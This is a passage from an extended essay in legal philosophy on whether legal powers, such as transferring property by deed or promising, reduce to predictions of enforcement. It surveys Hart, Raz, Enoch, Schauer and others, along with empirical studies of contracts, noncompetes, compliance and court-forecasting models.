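This still does not separate a lack of power from a bad use of it. Suppose the judge tries the £80 case, as he is entitled to, but gets the law wrong. That order will also stand unless someone appeals and a higher court reverses it. Hart distinguished reversing an order from quashing it for lack of jurisdiction. A higher court may quash an order even though the judge was right about both the law and the facts, because he, rather than some other judge, made it.

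An observer who forecasts only whether the bailiff will come might therefore treat the two orders alike. A long enough forecast can distinguish them. After the higher court quashes the £150 order, A may be able to bring the same claim in a court that has jurisdiction and win there, but if it reverses the £80 order because A's claim was bad in law, A has probably lost for good. The observer would hardly know to look for this difference, though, unless she already had some idea of what jurisdiction was.

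Lawyers also disagree about the status of some official acts before a court quashes them. Elliott and Murray (2025), in *In Defence of Classical Administrative Law*, describe the classical view that unlawful administrative acts are void from the start and that a court quashing one only declares this. They note that recent legislation, judgments and academic writing appear to cast doubt on this view. On the classical view, officials could spend months carrying out a decision that never had legal effect. If quashing instead ends a legal effect that the decision had, legal effect and enforcement match much more closely during those months.

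Hart ended the regress about officials with the rule of recognition, which exists because officials accept it. Kramer (2018) argues in *Power-conferring Laws and the Rule of Recognition* that this rule must give officials powers as well as duties, since otherwise their findings about the law would bind nobody. Hart's theory then seems circular, because officials sustain the rule by accepting it and the rule gives them their authority as officials. Hart can reply that the rule and the officials come into existence together, in a group of people who already treat each other's decisions as binding. But a reductionist can begin with the same group, although she can't describe it purely in terms of physical control, because its members' attitudes hold it together.

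### Hart's return to the subject through Bentham

Hart later called his 1961 treatment of powers inadequate. He had since studied Bentham's *Of Laws in General*, which was not published in any form until 1945, and was astonished to find how much of the work on powers Bentham had already done.

Bentham thought that a lawmaker leaves blanks for other people to fill in. A general law sets out the duties of judges, and whoever appoints a judge supplies a name. Hart compares this to an owner who signs a deed and so appoints A to the "office" of owner. People who make a contract fill in even more, because they settle what someone has to do as well as who has to do it. This idea makes the fragment theory much more attractive, because it explains how private people help make law without giving commands.

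Hart disagreed with Bentham about how people get these powers. Bentham often wrote as if the sovereign conferred a power by permitting someone to use it. But in most legal systems a thief can sometimes make a valid sale of stolen goods, even though selling them is an offence. Someone with no power over a house can also sign a deed for it without breaking any law, but the deed will transfer nothing. An observer who treated punishment as a sign of invalidity would therefore get both cases wrong.

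In the 1972 essay, Hart also wrote that the words of an appointment or a transfer have "legal normative effects or consequences, not natural effects". He meant that these words make later acts right or wrong, not that they cause people to do things. In his non-legal example, once a baby has been named at a christening, it is incorrect to call her something else, although no sovereign has commanded anybody to use the name.

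A prediction theorist can answer that the words cause things, because relatives and bailiffs respond to them. Hart's distinction doesn't prove that describing a deed in normative terms adds a further fact. The description may only express the same facts as seen by someone who accepts the rules.

Hart still believed that rules conferring powers are separate laws, because they resemble "instructions how to bring about certain results". But he now presented this as a question about how to count laws, and he did not claim to have settled it. This seems a weak basis for resisting a reduction, because the same wills are valid whether we count the two-witness rule as one law or as part of forty others.

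### The point of view of someone who holds a power

Hart insisted in 1961 that we look at powers from the point of view of those who exercise them, but Kramer complains that Hart never described that point of view. Hart's account of accepting a rule emphasizes criticizing people who break it. That fits a rule about taking off hats in church but not the rule on wills, since a man who dies without making a will has not broken it.

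Kramer sketches two ways to fill the gap and thinks a full account of accepting a power-conferring rule would probably need both. In the first, a person who accepts the rule generally recognizes when someone has used the power and adjusts her conduct accordingly, as a registrar does when she enters A's name because the owner has signed a valid deed. She also corrects people who fail to do this and accepts such correction herself. In the second, she tends to use her own power when doing so would plainly be beneficial and legitimate, and she criticizes people who persistently neglect theirs.

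Kramer argues that we can criticize someone for being obtuse or imprudent without accusing him of breaking a rule. A father of four who keeps putting off his will may be foolish, but he has no duty to make one. This is Kramer's answer to the objection that he has only described people who accept certain duties, such as a duty to recognize deeds or to make a will.

The omission affects Hart's whole theory, because he held that a legal system exists only if its officials accept the rules for changing the law, and most of these rules only confer powers. Kramer's idea of recognizing the effects of a power would explain what the officials have to accept. It would also give an outside observer something to look for besides penalties, such as whether the registrar, the neighbours and A's bank start to treat A as the owner once the deed is signed, even if no one calls a bailiff.

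## Defences of prediction, force and social fact after Hart

After 1961, few philosophers of law defended the prediction theory in the form that Hart had attacked. Some argued that the American realists had never held it. Others questioned whose point of view Hart had adopted, or complained that his followers had forgotten how much law depends on force. Critics also asked whether Hart had only replaced one reduction with another. Raz moved further from the prediction theory than Hart had, developing an account in which normative powers depend on what it is good for people to be able to do.

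### Leiter on what the realists were doing

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues that Llewellyn, Frank and the other American realists wanted to explain how judges decide cases and were not defining law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* sets out his argument. In most litigated disputes, the statutes and precedents would let a competent judge justify more than one result, so something else must explain her choice, such as her sense of fairness or her knowledge of how merchants usually behave. A lawyer who wants to forecast her decision should study these things as well as the rules. On this reading, as on Grey's reading of Holmes, "law is prediction" is advice to lawyers, and Hart's point about the judge does not count against it.

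Leiter compares the realists with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in 1969 that nobody can derive scientific theories from sensory evidence, because the same evidence always fits more than one theory. Quine suggested that philosophers stop trying and let psychologists study how people get from evidence to theory. Leiter's realists likewise stop asking which decision the legal reasons justify and ask what causes judges to decide as they do.

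A realist of Leiter's kind would rarely need his own methods to explain an owner's deed to A. If the owner signs before witnesses and nobody objects, the realist can say that the statute makes A the owner. His methods become useful if B sues, perhaps over whether a witness who watched by video was "present". If the owner only promised A the house, and A then paid for a new roof, the realist would expect the judge's sense of fairness to affect the result of a lawsuit. But if nobody ever sues, he has no view on whether the owner owes A anything.

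Leiter's defence creates a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce law to prediction. To say that the legal reasons leave a case open, a realist must know which reasons are legal. If a judge's sense of fairness were part of the law, for example, the law might settle the case. The realist cannot use "what the courts will do" as his test, because the court will do something in every case, and the law would then never leave a case open. He therefore needs a test of law that is not a prediction. Leiter accepts this, and credits the realists with a tacit "hard" positivism, on which only sources such as statutes and past judgments make something law.

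He has suggested that social science could supply the test. Political scientists who model judicial decisions separate the influence of law from the influence of judges' political attitudes, and they count as law roughly what a hard positivist would. If these models were very successful, we might adopt their concept of law, much as physics led people to abandon Kant's view that space must be Euclidean. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the best of them predict decisions only slightly better than a coin toss.

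Leiter's history is also open to dispute. Dagan (2024), in *The Real Legacy of American Legal Realism*, argues that the realists distinguished legal doctrine from law, so they did not equate law with statutes and precedents. A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell finds an outright prediction theory in Llewellyn's *The Theory of Rules*, published only in 2011. The reviewer distinguishes this theory from the cruder view that the law on a set of facts is whatever judgment the court finally gives. For Llewellyn, law consists of patterns in the behaviour of judges and other officials, and to make a claim about the law is to say that such a pattern exists.

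Llewellyn's version survives one of Hart's arguments. It allows that even the highest court can get the law wrong, because a single judgment can depart from a pattern. But it does not explain why the pattern should give a judge a reason to continue it. Leiter may well be right about what the realists did best, but at least one of them also held the kind of theory that Hart criticised.

### Perry's defence of the bad man

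The legal philosopher Stephen Perry thinks Hart never justified starting with people who accept rules. Perry's *Holmes versus Hart* (2000) treats the dispute as being about whether Holmes's bad man is a proper starting point for a theory of law. In *Human Agency in Law and Jurisprudence* (2013), Jessica Murphy explains that Perry finds two ideas in Hart's word "external": a method that records what people do without asking how they see it, and a claim that people obey the law because of incentives such as fines.

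A theorist who studies law through the views of the people living under it, as Hart recommended, can still arrive at Holmes's picture of law, in which people are moved only by sanctions. If a researcher interviewed everyone in a town about how the law affects their decisions, they might all say that they think only about fines. Perry concludes that Hart needed a further reason to favour the point of view of people who accept rules, and that this reason would have to be moral, such as the value of seeing law as a form of guidance.

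Shapiro replied to Perry in *The Bad Man and the Internal Point of View* (2000). He grants that the bad man is an insider but argues that Holmes and Hart differ in what their theories can describe. Hart can describe the bad man as someone who treats a rule as a sign of trouble, but Holmes can't describe someone who treats a duty as a standard, because he has defined a duty as the prospect of trouble. Hart therefore needs no moral argument and need not claim that people who accept rules are common or admirable.

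A follower of Holmes could answer that a theory of law need not cover every attitude to law, just as an economist can explain money without a theory of misers. But the bad man's predictions succeed only because judges apply rules in cases where nobody would punish them for doing otherwise. If the judges were bad men too, he would have to predict their private interests, and his lawyer's books would not help him much. Perry is right that the bad man's questions are legitimate, but they do not explain the institution that makes it possible to answer them.

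Jessica Murphy thinks the disagreement is deeper than either Perry or Shapiro allows. She traces it to rival views of human action, and asks whether following a rule is a basic fact about people or something to explain by physical and psychological causes. Bentham took the second view. He analysed "obligation" by replacing whole sentences that contain the word with sentences about likely suffering. Hart listed several ways in which this departs from what lawyers and ordinary people mean, but granted that Bentham could dismiss them all by saying he was proposing a better concept rather than reporting the old one.

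This is probably the best reply to Hart's arguments from ordinary speech. It drops the claim about meaning but keeps the claim about existence. However, the new concept must still serve the useful purposes of the old one, including justifying a judge's orders.

The bad man would care somewhat about the deed, because it affects whether anyone will throw him out. He would ignore the owner's unenforced promise to A unless breaking it might lose him friends or business.

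### Schauer on the force of law

Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, conceded in *The Force of Law* (2015) that "noncoercive law both can and does exist", the point on which Hart's followers had most insisted. But according to Nunez's *The Forces in Law* (2017), he objected that philosophers had lost interest in coercion after finding that something could be law without it. Schauer thought that law is commonly and valuably coercive, and that a feature can be important without being essential. A study of only the features every bird must have would leave out flight, because penguins cannot fly, even though flight is important to understanding most birds.

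Schauer had earlier criticised Hart for concentrating on the "puzzled man", suggesting that this would be an odd choice if most people turned out to resemble the bad man. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford and a critic of positivism, rejected the criticism in *Hart and the Concepts of Law* (2006). He argued that Hart naturally imagined people who need to know what the law permits or requires, because Hart was asking how we decide this and regarded that question as conceptual. Dworkin concluded that the number of such people could not undermine Hart's choice.

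Dworkin's reply protects Hart's account of what legal statements mean. It does less to protect the neglect of coercion, because Schauer wanted to know why law works as well as it does, and for that purpose the number of puzzled people matters a good deal. (Research on why people comply can help here, but it cannot settle what a power is.)

Leslie Green answered Schauer in "The Forces of Law: Duty, Coercion, and Power" (2016). He pointed out that legal philosophers had written at length about features that law has but does not need. He also distinguished coercion from two other things people call the force of law, its imposition of duties and its social power. For example, a tax office may get people to pay by threatening them, convincing them that they owe the money, or having employers deduct it from their wages. Only the threat is coercion in the ordinary sense, so counting every payment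 as a success for coercion would overrate it.

Some writers go further than Schauer. Ekow Yankah holds that coercion is part of the concept of a legal norm. Nunez defends a version of Kelsen's view that every complete legal norm has a sanction, but only by using "sanction" in an unusually wide sense that covers any consequence, welcome or not, that a norm attaches to conduct. In his example, officials remove people from their homes after an earthquake because the buildings may collapse. The officials coerce the residents but do not sanction them, because the removal responds to the earthquake and not to anything the residents did.

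Under so wide a definition, A's becoming the owner counts as a "sanction" of the signature on the deed. Every legal norm may then have a sanction, but the definition no longer connects the owner's power with enforcement by bailiffs. Hart could accept almost all of this, because he objected to treating the rule on deeds as a threat, and a welcome consequence is not a threat.

Schauer's more modest thesis fits this example better. The deed is valid whether or not any official ever acts on it, but the availability of officials helps explain why A wants a deed rather than the owner's word, why a bank will lend against the house, and perhaps why B stays away. The thesis concerns law, so it doesn't cover the owner's unenforced promise, which still gives A something to rely on even though no official will help.

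### Whether Hart was a reductionist too

Hart held that a legal system rests on rules that officials accept. If those rules are only facts about officials, then the owner's power also rests on facts about what people do and think, though not on force. Dworkin in 1972 and Raz in 1975 described Hart as holding that social rules exist when people behave in certain ways. Raz called this the "practice theory", which became its usual name. Shapiro attributes to Hart the view that a social rule "just is a social practice". In *Legality* (2011), he argued that this view is a category mistake, because a rule is an abstract thing and a practice is a series of events that happen at particular times and places.

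Toh (2014), in *Four Neglected Prescriptions of Hartian Legal Philosophy*, denies that Hart made this mistake. Hart followed Bentham's advice to define whole sentences rather than single words. He therefore looked at how people use a sentence such as "There is a rule against smoking", which can be an internal or an external statement. Only the external statement is about a practice, so it would be odd if Hart had concluded that "rule" stands for a practice.

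Toh presents this as an alternative reading, to be judged more by the possibilities it opens up than by its fidelity to Hart. He reports that John Gardner, another prominent reader of Hart, doubted that the advice about whole sentences played much part in Hart's later thinking. He also notes that in 1956 the philosopher U. T. Place distinguished an "is" of definition from an "is" of composition, which corresponds closely to the difference between the meaning claim and the existence claim. Toh sets this distinction aside for his own purposes, though he thinks Hart consistently overlooked it. But it limits what Toh's argument can prove about reduction, because Hart's refusal to define "rule" as "practice" is no evidence that he thought rules involve anything more than practices.

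A reductionist can also avoid the category mistake by saying that a rule is an abstract thing, like a recipe, and that it is in force in a group because people there follow and accept it. This is enough for an account of powers. The owner wants the rule on deeds to be in force where her house stands, whatever kind of object the rule is.

On this middle position, the owner can give A the house because officials generally accept their parliament's statutes as law, and one of those statutes lets a witnessed deed transfer ownership. The owner keeps this power even if A bribes a judge or the district's only bailiff breaks a leg, because the officials' acceptance of the rules does not depend on a single case.

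The position also accounts for promises better than a theory of enforcement can. Hart wrote that promising depends on rules under which certain words bind the person who uses them. If the owner and A live among people who accept such a rule, her promise binds her under it even if nobody is left to reproach her, because the rule is in force through the group's general acceptance. An observer could discover that acceptance by listening to how people talk about promises, without waiting for a penalty.

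She discovers, though, that the promise binds by the standards of that group. Hart's account of social rules was not meant to answer the further question of whether the owner really ought to keep it.

### Raz on powers that are good to have

Raz wanted an account of promises that did not depend on anyone's practice. Liam Murphy's *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All* (2025), the most thorough recent attack on that account, sets out the steps of Raz's reasoning. On Raz's view, an act exercises a normative power only if the reason for recognising its effect on what people owe is that it is desirable for them to be able to produce such effects at will. Having a child creates duties but fails this test, because the reason for those duties is the child's needs, not the value of letting adults acquire duties.

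In law, the test only classifies acts whose effects a rule has already established. A dean can suspend students if the university's rules grant that power, even if it would be better for a committee to decide. Likewise, the deed transfers the house because the law gives it that effect, and it counts as the exercise of a power because lawmakers thought people should be able to give houses away.

Raz gave desirability a much larger role outside law, where there may be no rule to consult. In a late paper on normative powers, he held that a justification for a power is enough for it to exist. He thought the owner's promise to A binds her because it is desirable that people be able to bind themselves and give others rights. On his view, it binds her as soon as she makes it, even if A does not rely on it and no one accepts a rule about promises.

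The legal scholar Donald Regan objected in 1989 that Raz was arguing "it would be good if this were so, therefore it is so". Raz replied, using charity as an example, that if people had a duty to give, they would give, and since it is good that they give, we may conclude, other things being equal, that they have the duty. Liam Murphy finds this puzzling, because people give when they believe they have a duty, and they could believe this even if they had none.

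He adds an example of two farmers, Bert and Kurt. On Sunday they agree that Kurt will help Bert on Monday and that Bert will help Kurt on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, and calls the deal off. Bert has made no other plans and has lost nothing by the agreement. If we consider only these two men, it is hard to see why binding Kurt would be desirable. The benefits appear when we consider a whole society in which people keep their agreements. A legislature can reason from such benefits because it can enact and enforce a rule, but a philosopher does not put the rule in force by concluding that it would be useful.

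Some defenders of a natural power to promise appeal to autonomy. Gary Watson argues that the ability to bind ourselves, like the ability to consent, is part of our standing to decide how others may treat us. Liam Murphy accepts this for consent but doesn't think consent is a separate power, since a right over a diary, for example, is already a right to decide who reads it. He thinks promising is different because we can imagine people who choose freely and give consent but cannot bind themselves now to do something next year. They would have fewer options than we do but would still be autonomous.

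Many promises get some of their weight from reliance. Neil MacCormick imagined a man on a cliff who lowers a rope to someone below as the tide comes in. The person below waits for the rope and loses the chance to run along the beach to a path. If the man drops the rope, he does serious harm, although he never promised anything. If A gives up a flat because the owner of a house promised it to her, the owner has some responsibility for the loss. This part of what the owner owes depends on facts that an observer could record, such as A giving up the flat, and that do not involve officials. But if A has done nothing in reliance on the promise, only the normative power Raz describes or a social practice could explain why the owner owes her anything.

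Raz's account is therefore the hardest to reconcile with reductionism. An observer who knew everything about the bailiffs and about what people accept would still have to judge what it is desirable for people to be able to do. Liam Murphy's objections make this a doubtful basis for powers outside law. However, they do not support the prediction theory, because the social practice Murphy prefers, following Hume, is not a forecast of enforcement either.

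### Enoch and the price of milk

Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, asks how anyone could create a reason just by willing it. David Enoch had already given an answer that removes much of the mystery in "Giving Practical Reasons" (2011). When a grocer raises the price of milk, he gives his customers a reason to buy less. They already had a reason to save money, which amounts to a reason to buy less milk if the price goes up. By raising the price, he meets that condition rather than creating a reason from nothing. Enoch calls this triggering a reason.

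Enoch thinks that requests, commands and promises give people reasons in the same way as a grocer's price rise, with some special intentions added. Someone who makes a request intends to give the hearer a reason, communicates that intention, and means the reason to depend on the hearer's recognising it. The grocer needs none of these intentions, since customers have a reason to buy less even if the price went up by mistake. Manson applies a similar account to consent, and holds that no one can complete an act of consent in the mind alone. This helps an outside observer, who will always have some behaviour to look for.

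For the unenforced promise, the standing reason would be something like a reason to do what one has promised. For the deed, it would be a reason for B to stay out of any house that its owner has validly given to A, and the owner's words make that condition true. One version of the picture Pruss proposes also includes an underlying conditional fact of this kind.

Enoch's account explains much of what happens at the moment of signing. Signing makes a condition true, and B acquires a duty without any further event in the world. But the conditional reason existed before the signing, and it is as much a matter of "ought" as the duty it produces. Kelsen's if-clause also left an "ought" unreduced. A reductionist who adopts Enoch's account still has to explain the conditional reason, and Enoch, who believes in moral facts that do not reduce to natural ones, would not expect her to succeed.

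Philosophers disagree about where such standing reasons come from. Lewinsohn traces promises to conventional norms. *Normative powers without conventions* replies that the principle giving a promise its effect can be true even if no society accepts it. Faggion (2026), in *Who believes in robust normative powers?*, asks what kind of moral principle could support such powers and concludes that the powers are closer to ordinary moral experience than their almost magical appearance suggests. If such a principle can be true where nobody accepts it, any survey of behaviour or attitudes could miss some binding promises. The problem is smaller for legal powers because legislatures and courts publish most of their conditions.

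### Which reduction each position accepts

Some of the entries below are inferences, because Raz and Enoch were not writing about enforcement.

| Position | Meaning claim | Existence claim | Matching claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiter's realists | Rejected | Rejected, since statutes and precedents determine what is law | Accepted in routine cases; in litigated ones a forecast needs the judge's other reasons too |
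| The bad man as Perry's starting point | Not needed | Left open | Accepted by anyone who asks only about consequences |
| Schauer | Rejected | Rejected, since some law is not coercive | Accepted as typical of law |
| Hart, as Shapiro reads him | Rejected | Rejected for enforcement, but accepted for social rules if the base is practice and acceptance | Accepted for ordinary cases in a working legal system |
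| Raz | Rejected | Rejected | At most for legal powers that officials respect |
| Enoch | Rejected | Rejected, since the standing reason remains | At most where officials act on the same conditions |

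## Evidence from citizens, contracts and courts, 1963 to 2026

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute have made claims about why people obey the law and what people count as law. Researchers have since gathered evidence on these claims, many of them while studying other questions.

### Orders without contracts

Stewart Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to know who uses contract law and when. His paper *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) reported interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin.

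Under contract law, a buyer who orders 1,000 widgets at a dollar each must take all of them or pay the seller's expenses and lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel freely if they paid for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. One lawyer recalled that his clients objected when he called a cancellation a breach of contract, because they didn't think they were doing anything wrong.

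Sellers hardly ever sued. None of the 12 purchasing agents and 10 sales managers whom Macaulay asked about disputes had been involved in a contract case that went through trial. The two predictions that Holmes treated as one therefore differ in the widget example. A buyer who cancels will probably pay for some scrap and keep his supplier, but if the seller sued, a court would order the buyer to pay the lost profit as well. Only the prediction about the court matches the law, though a bad man in a purchasing department would care about what will probably happen to him.

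Macaulay also found the opposite case, in which people relied on agreements that Wisconsin courts probably would not enforce. These were requirements contracts, in which a supplier agrees to provide as much of an item as a firm turns out to need. Seven of the people he interviewed said their firms regularly used them in Wisconsin, and none of the seven thought the lack of a legal sanction made any difference. Three of them were company lawyers who knew the law.

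Other firms failed to form contracts and did not notice. A buyer would send an order with its own terms in small print on the back, the seller would accept on a form with different terms, and a clerk would file both. One packaging maker audited its orders for five days in each of four years. Depending on the year, the firm and its customer had agreed no terms or had formed no contract at all in 59.5 to 75 per cent of the orders. The firm risked a loss on these orders because it printed each customer's design on the packaging and could not resell it.

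Macaulay explained that this worked because firms wanted repeat orders and a good name. Some buyers sent their suppliers report cards, and a salesman might have dealt with the same purchasing agent for 25 years. People in business also widely accepted that they should honour their commitments.

A prediction theorist could explain why a requirements contract is worth having by counting lost orders as a kind of enforcement. But the theory would then treat such a contract like any other that a firm's reputation protects, and the three company lawyers knew there was a legal difference. The theorist would do better to say, as Hart would, that these firms had made promises without exercising a legal power.

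Law still affected some of these dealings. Macaulay observed that a firm's legal position could influence a negotiation even if nobody mentioned it, because demanding an acknowledged right is different from begging for a favour. That fits Hart's account of rules as standards, although an unspoken threat to sue would have a similar effect. Firms did go to court when they had no relationship left to protect. A typical case was a car dealer whose manufacturer had cancelled his franchise, leaving him with a lease and with tools that fitted no other make.

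Macaulay warned that his sample, which included 17 makers of machinery and no makers of food or textiles, might be considerably biased. Even a perfect sample would be evidence only of what people rely on when they make agreements. It could not settle whether the duty to take the widgets is a forecast about courts, because someone who thinks the duty is a conditional forecast can accept everything Macaulay found.

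### Clauses that no court will enforce

A noncompete clause bars a worker from joining a competitor for some time after leaving a job. Some American states enforce these clauses within limits, and others, such as California, do not. A California employer who gets a worker to sign one therefore generally creates no legal duty.

Workers often behave as if an unenforceable noncompete bound them. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used a national survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force. They found that people with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and moved to competitors less often, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. The clauses did not seem to reduce the number of job offers people received. But workers who turned down a competitor's offer frequently gave the clause as an important reason, even where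 no court would have enforced it.

*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara 2018), a working paper based on the same survey, found that how strictly a state enforced noncompetes was unrelated to whether workers saw their clause as a barrier. But workers who thought that their employer would sue and that a court would enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. This link became much weaker once the researchers accounted for whether the employer had reminded the worker about the clause. A reminder was associated with a 39-point increase in the likelihood of turning down an offer because of the clause.

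Many of these beliefs were false. According to a Jotwell review of later work by Prescott and Starr, about 75 per cent of employees in states that enforce noncompetes correctly thought them enforceable, and about 70 per cent of employees in the other states wrongly thought the same. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) also ran an experiment in which they told employees whether their clause was enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to affect their decisions about taking a new job.

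Survey answers cannot show that a noncompete clause caused people to stay in their jobs. Employers may use these clauses for workers who would have stayed anyway, and someone who turned down an offer for several reasons may remember only one.

Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, dealt with this problem by assigning noncompete clauses at random. They worked with two investment firms and sent nearly 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on behalf of one, Firm A. Some contracts had no noncompete, some had one on page seven, where Firm A had previously put it, and some had one on the first page that needed a separate signature. The clause lasted six months, applied anywhere in the United States and covered finance, technology, healthcare and several other fields, although the first task paid for an hour's work at most. The researchers required, as a condition of the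 experiment, that nobody ever enforce the clause.

About four weeks after the recruiters finished the task, a competitor, Firm B, offered them work. At first the clause had no detectable effect on whether they accepted. Then Firm A sent everyone a reminder of their obligations. After the reminder, the proportion working for Firm B was 36 per cent lower among recruiters offered the prominent clause, and 52 per cent lower among those offered the hidden clause, than among those offered no clause.

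Some recruiters had signed without opening page seven. Among those whose page seven contained no noncompete, 38 per cent were working for Firm B after the reminder. Including a noncompete on that page lowered that share by about 12 percentage points, even though these recruiters first learned of it from the reminder.

The effect of the clause did not differ meaningfully between recruiters from states that enforce noncompetes and recruiters from states that don't. Every contract also had a clause choosing Florida law and Florida courts, which weakens this evidence, because a recruiter in California could reasonably have wondered which state's law applied.

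In the last part of the experiment, Firm A released recruiters from the noncompete at random times. Those already released were 20 per cent more likely to apply for a job with a competitor than those still waiting. Releasing someone from a duty is an exercise of normative power, and here it changed what people did, although the real chance of a lawsuit was zero before and after. But the recruiters did not know that, and the reminder had told them that Firm A would monitor their compliance, so we cannot tell whether they stayed away from Firm B because they feared a lawsuit or because they thought they ought to keep their word.

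This evidence doesn't refute the prediction theory. If a California court will not enforce a clause, both Holmes and Hart can say that the worker has no legal duty to obey it, though for different reasons, and the surveys don't show whose reason is right. But the results count against using the bad man as a description of ordinary workers, because a well-advised bad man in California would ignore the clause and take the better job.

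The results are also a problem for Olivecrona's idea that a legislator's real power lies in people's trained responses to official texts. Employers seem able to draw on similar responses, since a printed clause and a stern email can keep a worker at home whether or not the law gives the employer the power to keep her there. Parties to a void deed may likewise carry on as if it were valid. If legal power were just the ability to produce this response, the employer in California would have it. Olivecrona considered legal powers imaginary, so he might not have minded, but anyone who identifies the power with its psychological effect has to explain why lawyers call one clause binding and the other void.

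### What people say about their reasons for obeying

In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and about a year later he interviewed 804 of them again. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people's moral views and their belief that the authorities had a right to be obeyed predicted their answers better than their estimates of the chance of getting caught did.

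These findings suggest that Hart was right not to treat fear as the normal motive for obedience. But people may not have been honest about shoplifting, and those who respect the police may differ in many other ways from those who do not. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and found many correlations between fair treatment by the police, belief in their legitimacy and obedience to the law, but little evidence that one caused another.

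Schauer, who stressed how much law depends on force, also distinguished doing what the law requires from doing it because the law requires it. If a man has never wanted to steal, the fact that he doesn't steal is no evidence that people obey the law because it is the law. Parking rules are a better test, since few people have moral views about which side of a street to park on.

Tyler asked only about duties, so his results provide little evidence about powers. A survey of why people make wills would have to ask about something else, such as what they expect to happen to their money. Even for duties, Austin could accept that most Chicagoans obey for moral reasons, since a person can face a chance of harm without thinking about it.

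### Angels, demons and a country without police

Hart and Raz used a thought experiment about angels to argue that law does not need coercion. The angels want to cooperate, but they still need rules about taxes and traffic, and someone to settle misunderstandings. Raz said "all" would recognise this as a legal system. Critics such as Kenneth Himma replied that ordinary people think of law as coercive.

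Miotto, Almeida and Struchiner (2023), in *Law, Coercion and Folk Intuitions*, put the question to 1,140 people in five studies, registering their predictions before each one. They recruited the participants through a website for online studies, and most were young and had no legal training. In the first study, 98 people read about the angels and rated the statement that this society "has a legal system" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 4.44, a little above the midpoint of 4. About 35 per cent disagreed, so Raz was wrong about "all". But people who thought that law without coercion made no sense should have strongly disagreed, and few did.

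The second study was about human societies. Each of 339 participants read about one country, and the descriptions varied in whether it had penalties, people who made sure others followed the rules, and citizens who mostly obeyed. Penalties mattered most by a wide margin, although the researchers had expected them to matter least. Obedience mattered least.

One possible explanation was that people call a system "legal" when they approve of it, and they approve of angels. To test this, the researchers invented a society of demons that had rules about torturing babies and puppies but needed no penalties, because the demons were loyal to their overlords. Participants gave the demons an average of 4.67 and a matching society of angels 4.99, so moral approval made little difference. Miotto and colleagues think it more likely that people doubt whether law could work among humans without coercion,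 although they did not test this directly.

They also found that people gave more weight to coercion when they answered in general terms. Participants who said that penalties were necessary for a legal system were often more lenient about a particular country that had none. In the last study, 97 people therefore each read one of two more detailed stories about humans. In one, a terrorist attack disarms the police and the army for several years and crime rises, but most people keep following the rules out of solidarity. The average rating was 4.74. In the other, peace-loving hippies live under gurus and have no penalties. The average rating was 4.06, not significantly different from the midpoint.

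Miotto and colleagues conclude that people tend to accept the possibility of human legal systems without coercion. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about angels. The country in the first story had police before the attack, and its people might expect to have them again, so participants may have thought of its legal system as damaged but still in existence. The story about the hippies is a better test, and participants were evenly divided on it.

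The story of the attack is still relevant to legal powers because people in it go on drawing up contracts and wills and transferring property. Under Corbin's formula, a deed signed in that country would transfer nothing if no official could respond to it. Participants who accepted that the country had a legal system would probably disagree. But the researchers asked only about the system as a whole, and someone could believe that a legal system survives without being sure that a particular deed still transfers property.

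These ratings bear most directly on the meaning claim. If many competent speakers call a system legal when it has no penalties, then "legal" probably does not mean "backed by force" in ordinary speech. Miotto and colleagues are more cautious about what law itself is. They hold that a widely shared intuition gives some reason to think a thing is possible, and that opponents then have to explain the intuition away. A reductionist could try to do this by arguing that the participants were picturing familiar courts and forgetting the enforcement that sustains them.

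### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Computers now do some of the forecasting that Holmes recommended to lawyers. In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a model that predicted United States Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each decision. It combined many simple decision trees, which sorted cases by facts such as the type of issue, the court the case came from and how each justice had voted before. It correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of case outcomes and 71.9 per cent of individual votes, which was better than guessing the most common recent result.

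The model did not use any statutes or precedents, but it is weak evidence for the realists' view that rules explain little, because the Supreme Court chooses most of its cases and tends to choose those on which lower courts disagree. It does not hear cases about whether an ordinary deed with two witnesses is valid. A model of the whole legal system, including all the deeds that people never dispute, would be right far more often, and a very simple version could apply the rule on deeds.

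The model's predictions also pose a problem for a reduction. It predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse a judgment, and reversing a judgment is an exercise of legal power. The researchers also relied on a database that already recorded who the justices were and which of their acts counted as votes. Holmes needed a forecast of what officials would physically do. To get from "reverse" to a bailiff at somebody's door, we have to add that lower courts and bailiffs will treat the reversal as binding.

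Language models can work from the text of a case, which lets them use the law as well as the judge's habits, but researchers have to be careful about which text they use. In 2023, Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7 per cent of them predicted court decisions. Many of the others used text that the court wrote after deciding. A judge who has already decided to evict B is likely to describe the facts in a way that makes the eviction look right, and a program that detects this slant is not forecasting the decision.

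Even if a model correctly predicted every ruling using only what the parties file before the hearing, it would not follow that a duty is a forecast. Lawyers would use the model every day, and Holmes's advice to them would seem very good, but the judge, like Hart's cricket scorer, would still have a rule to apply.

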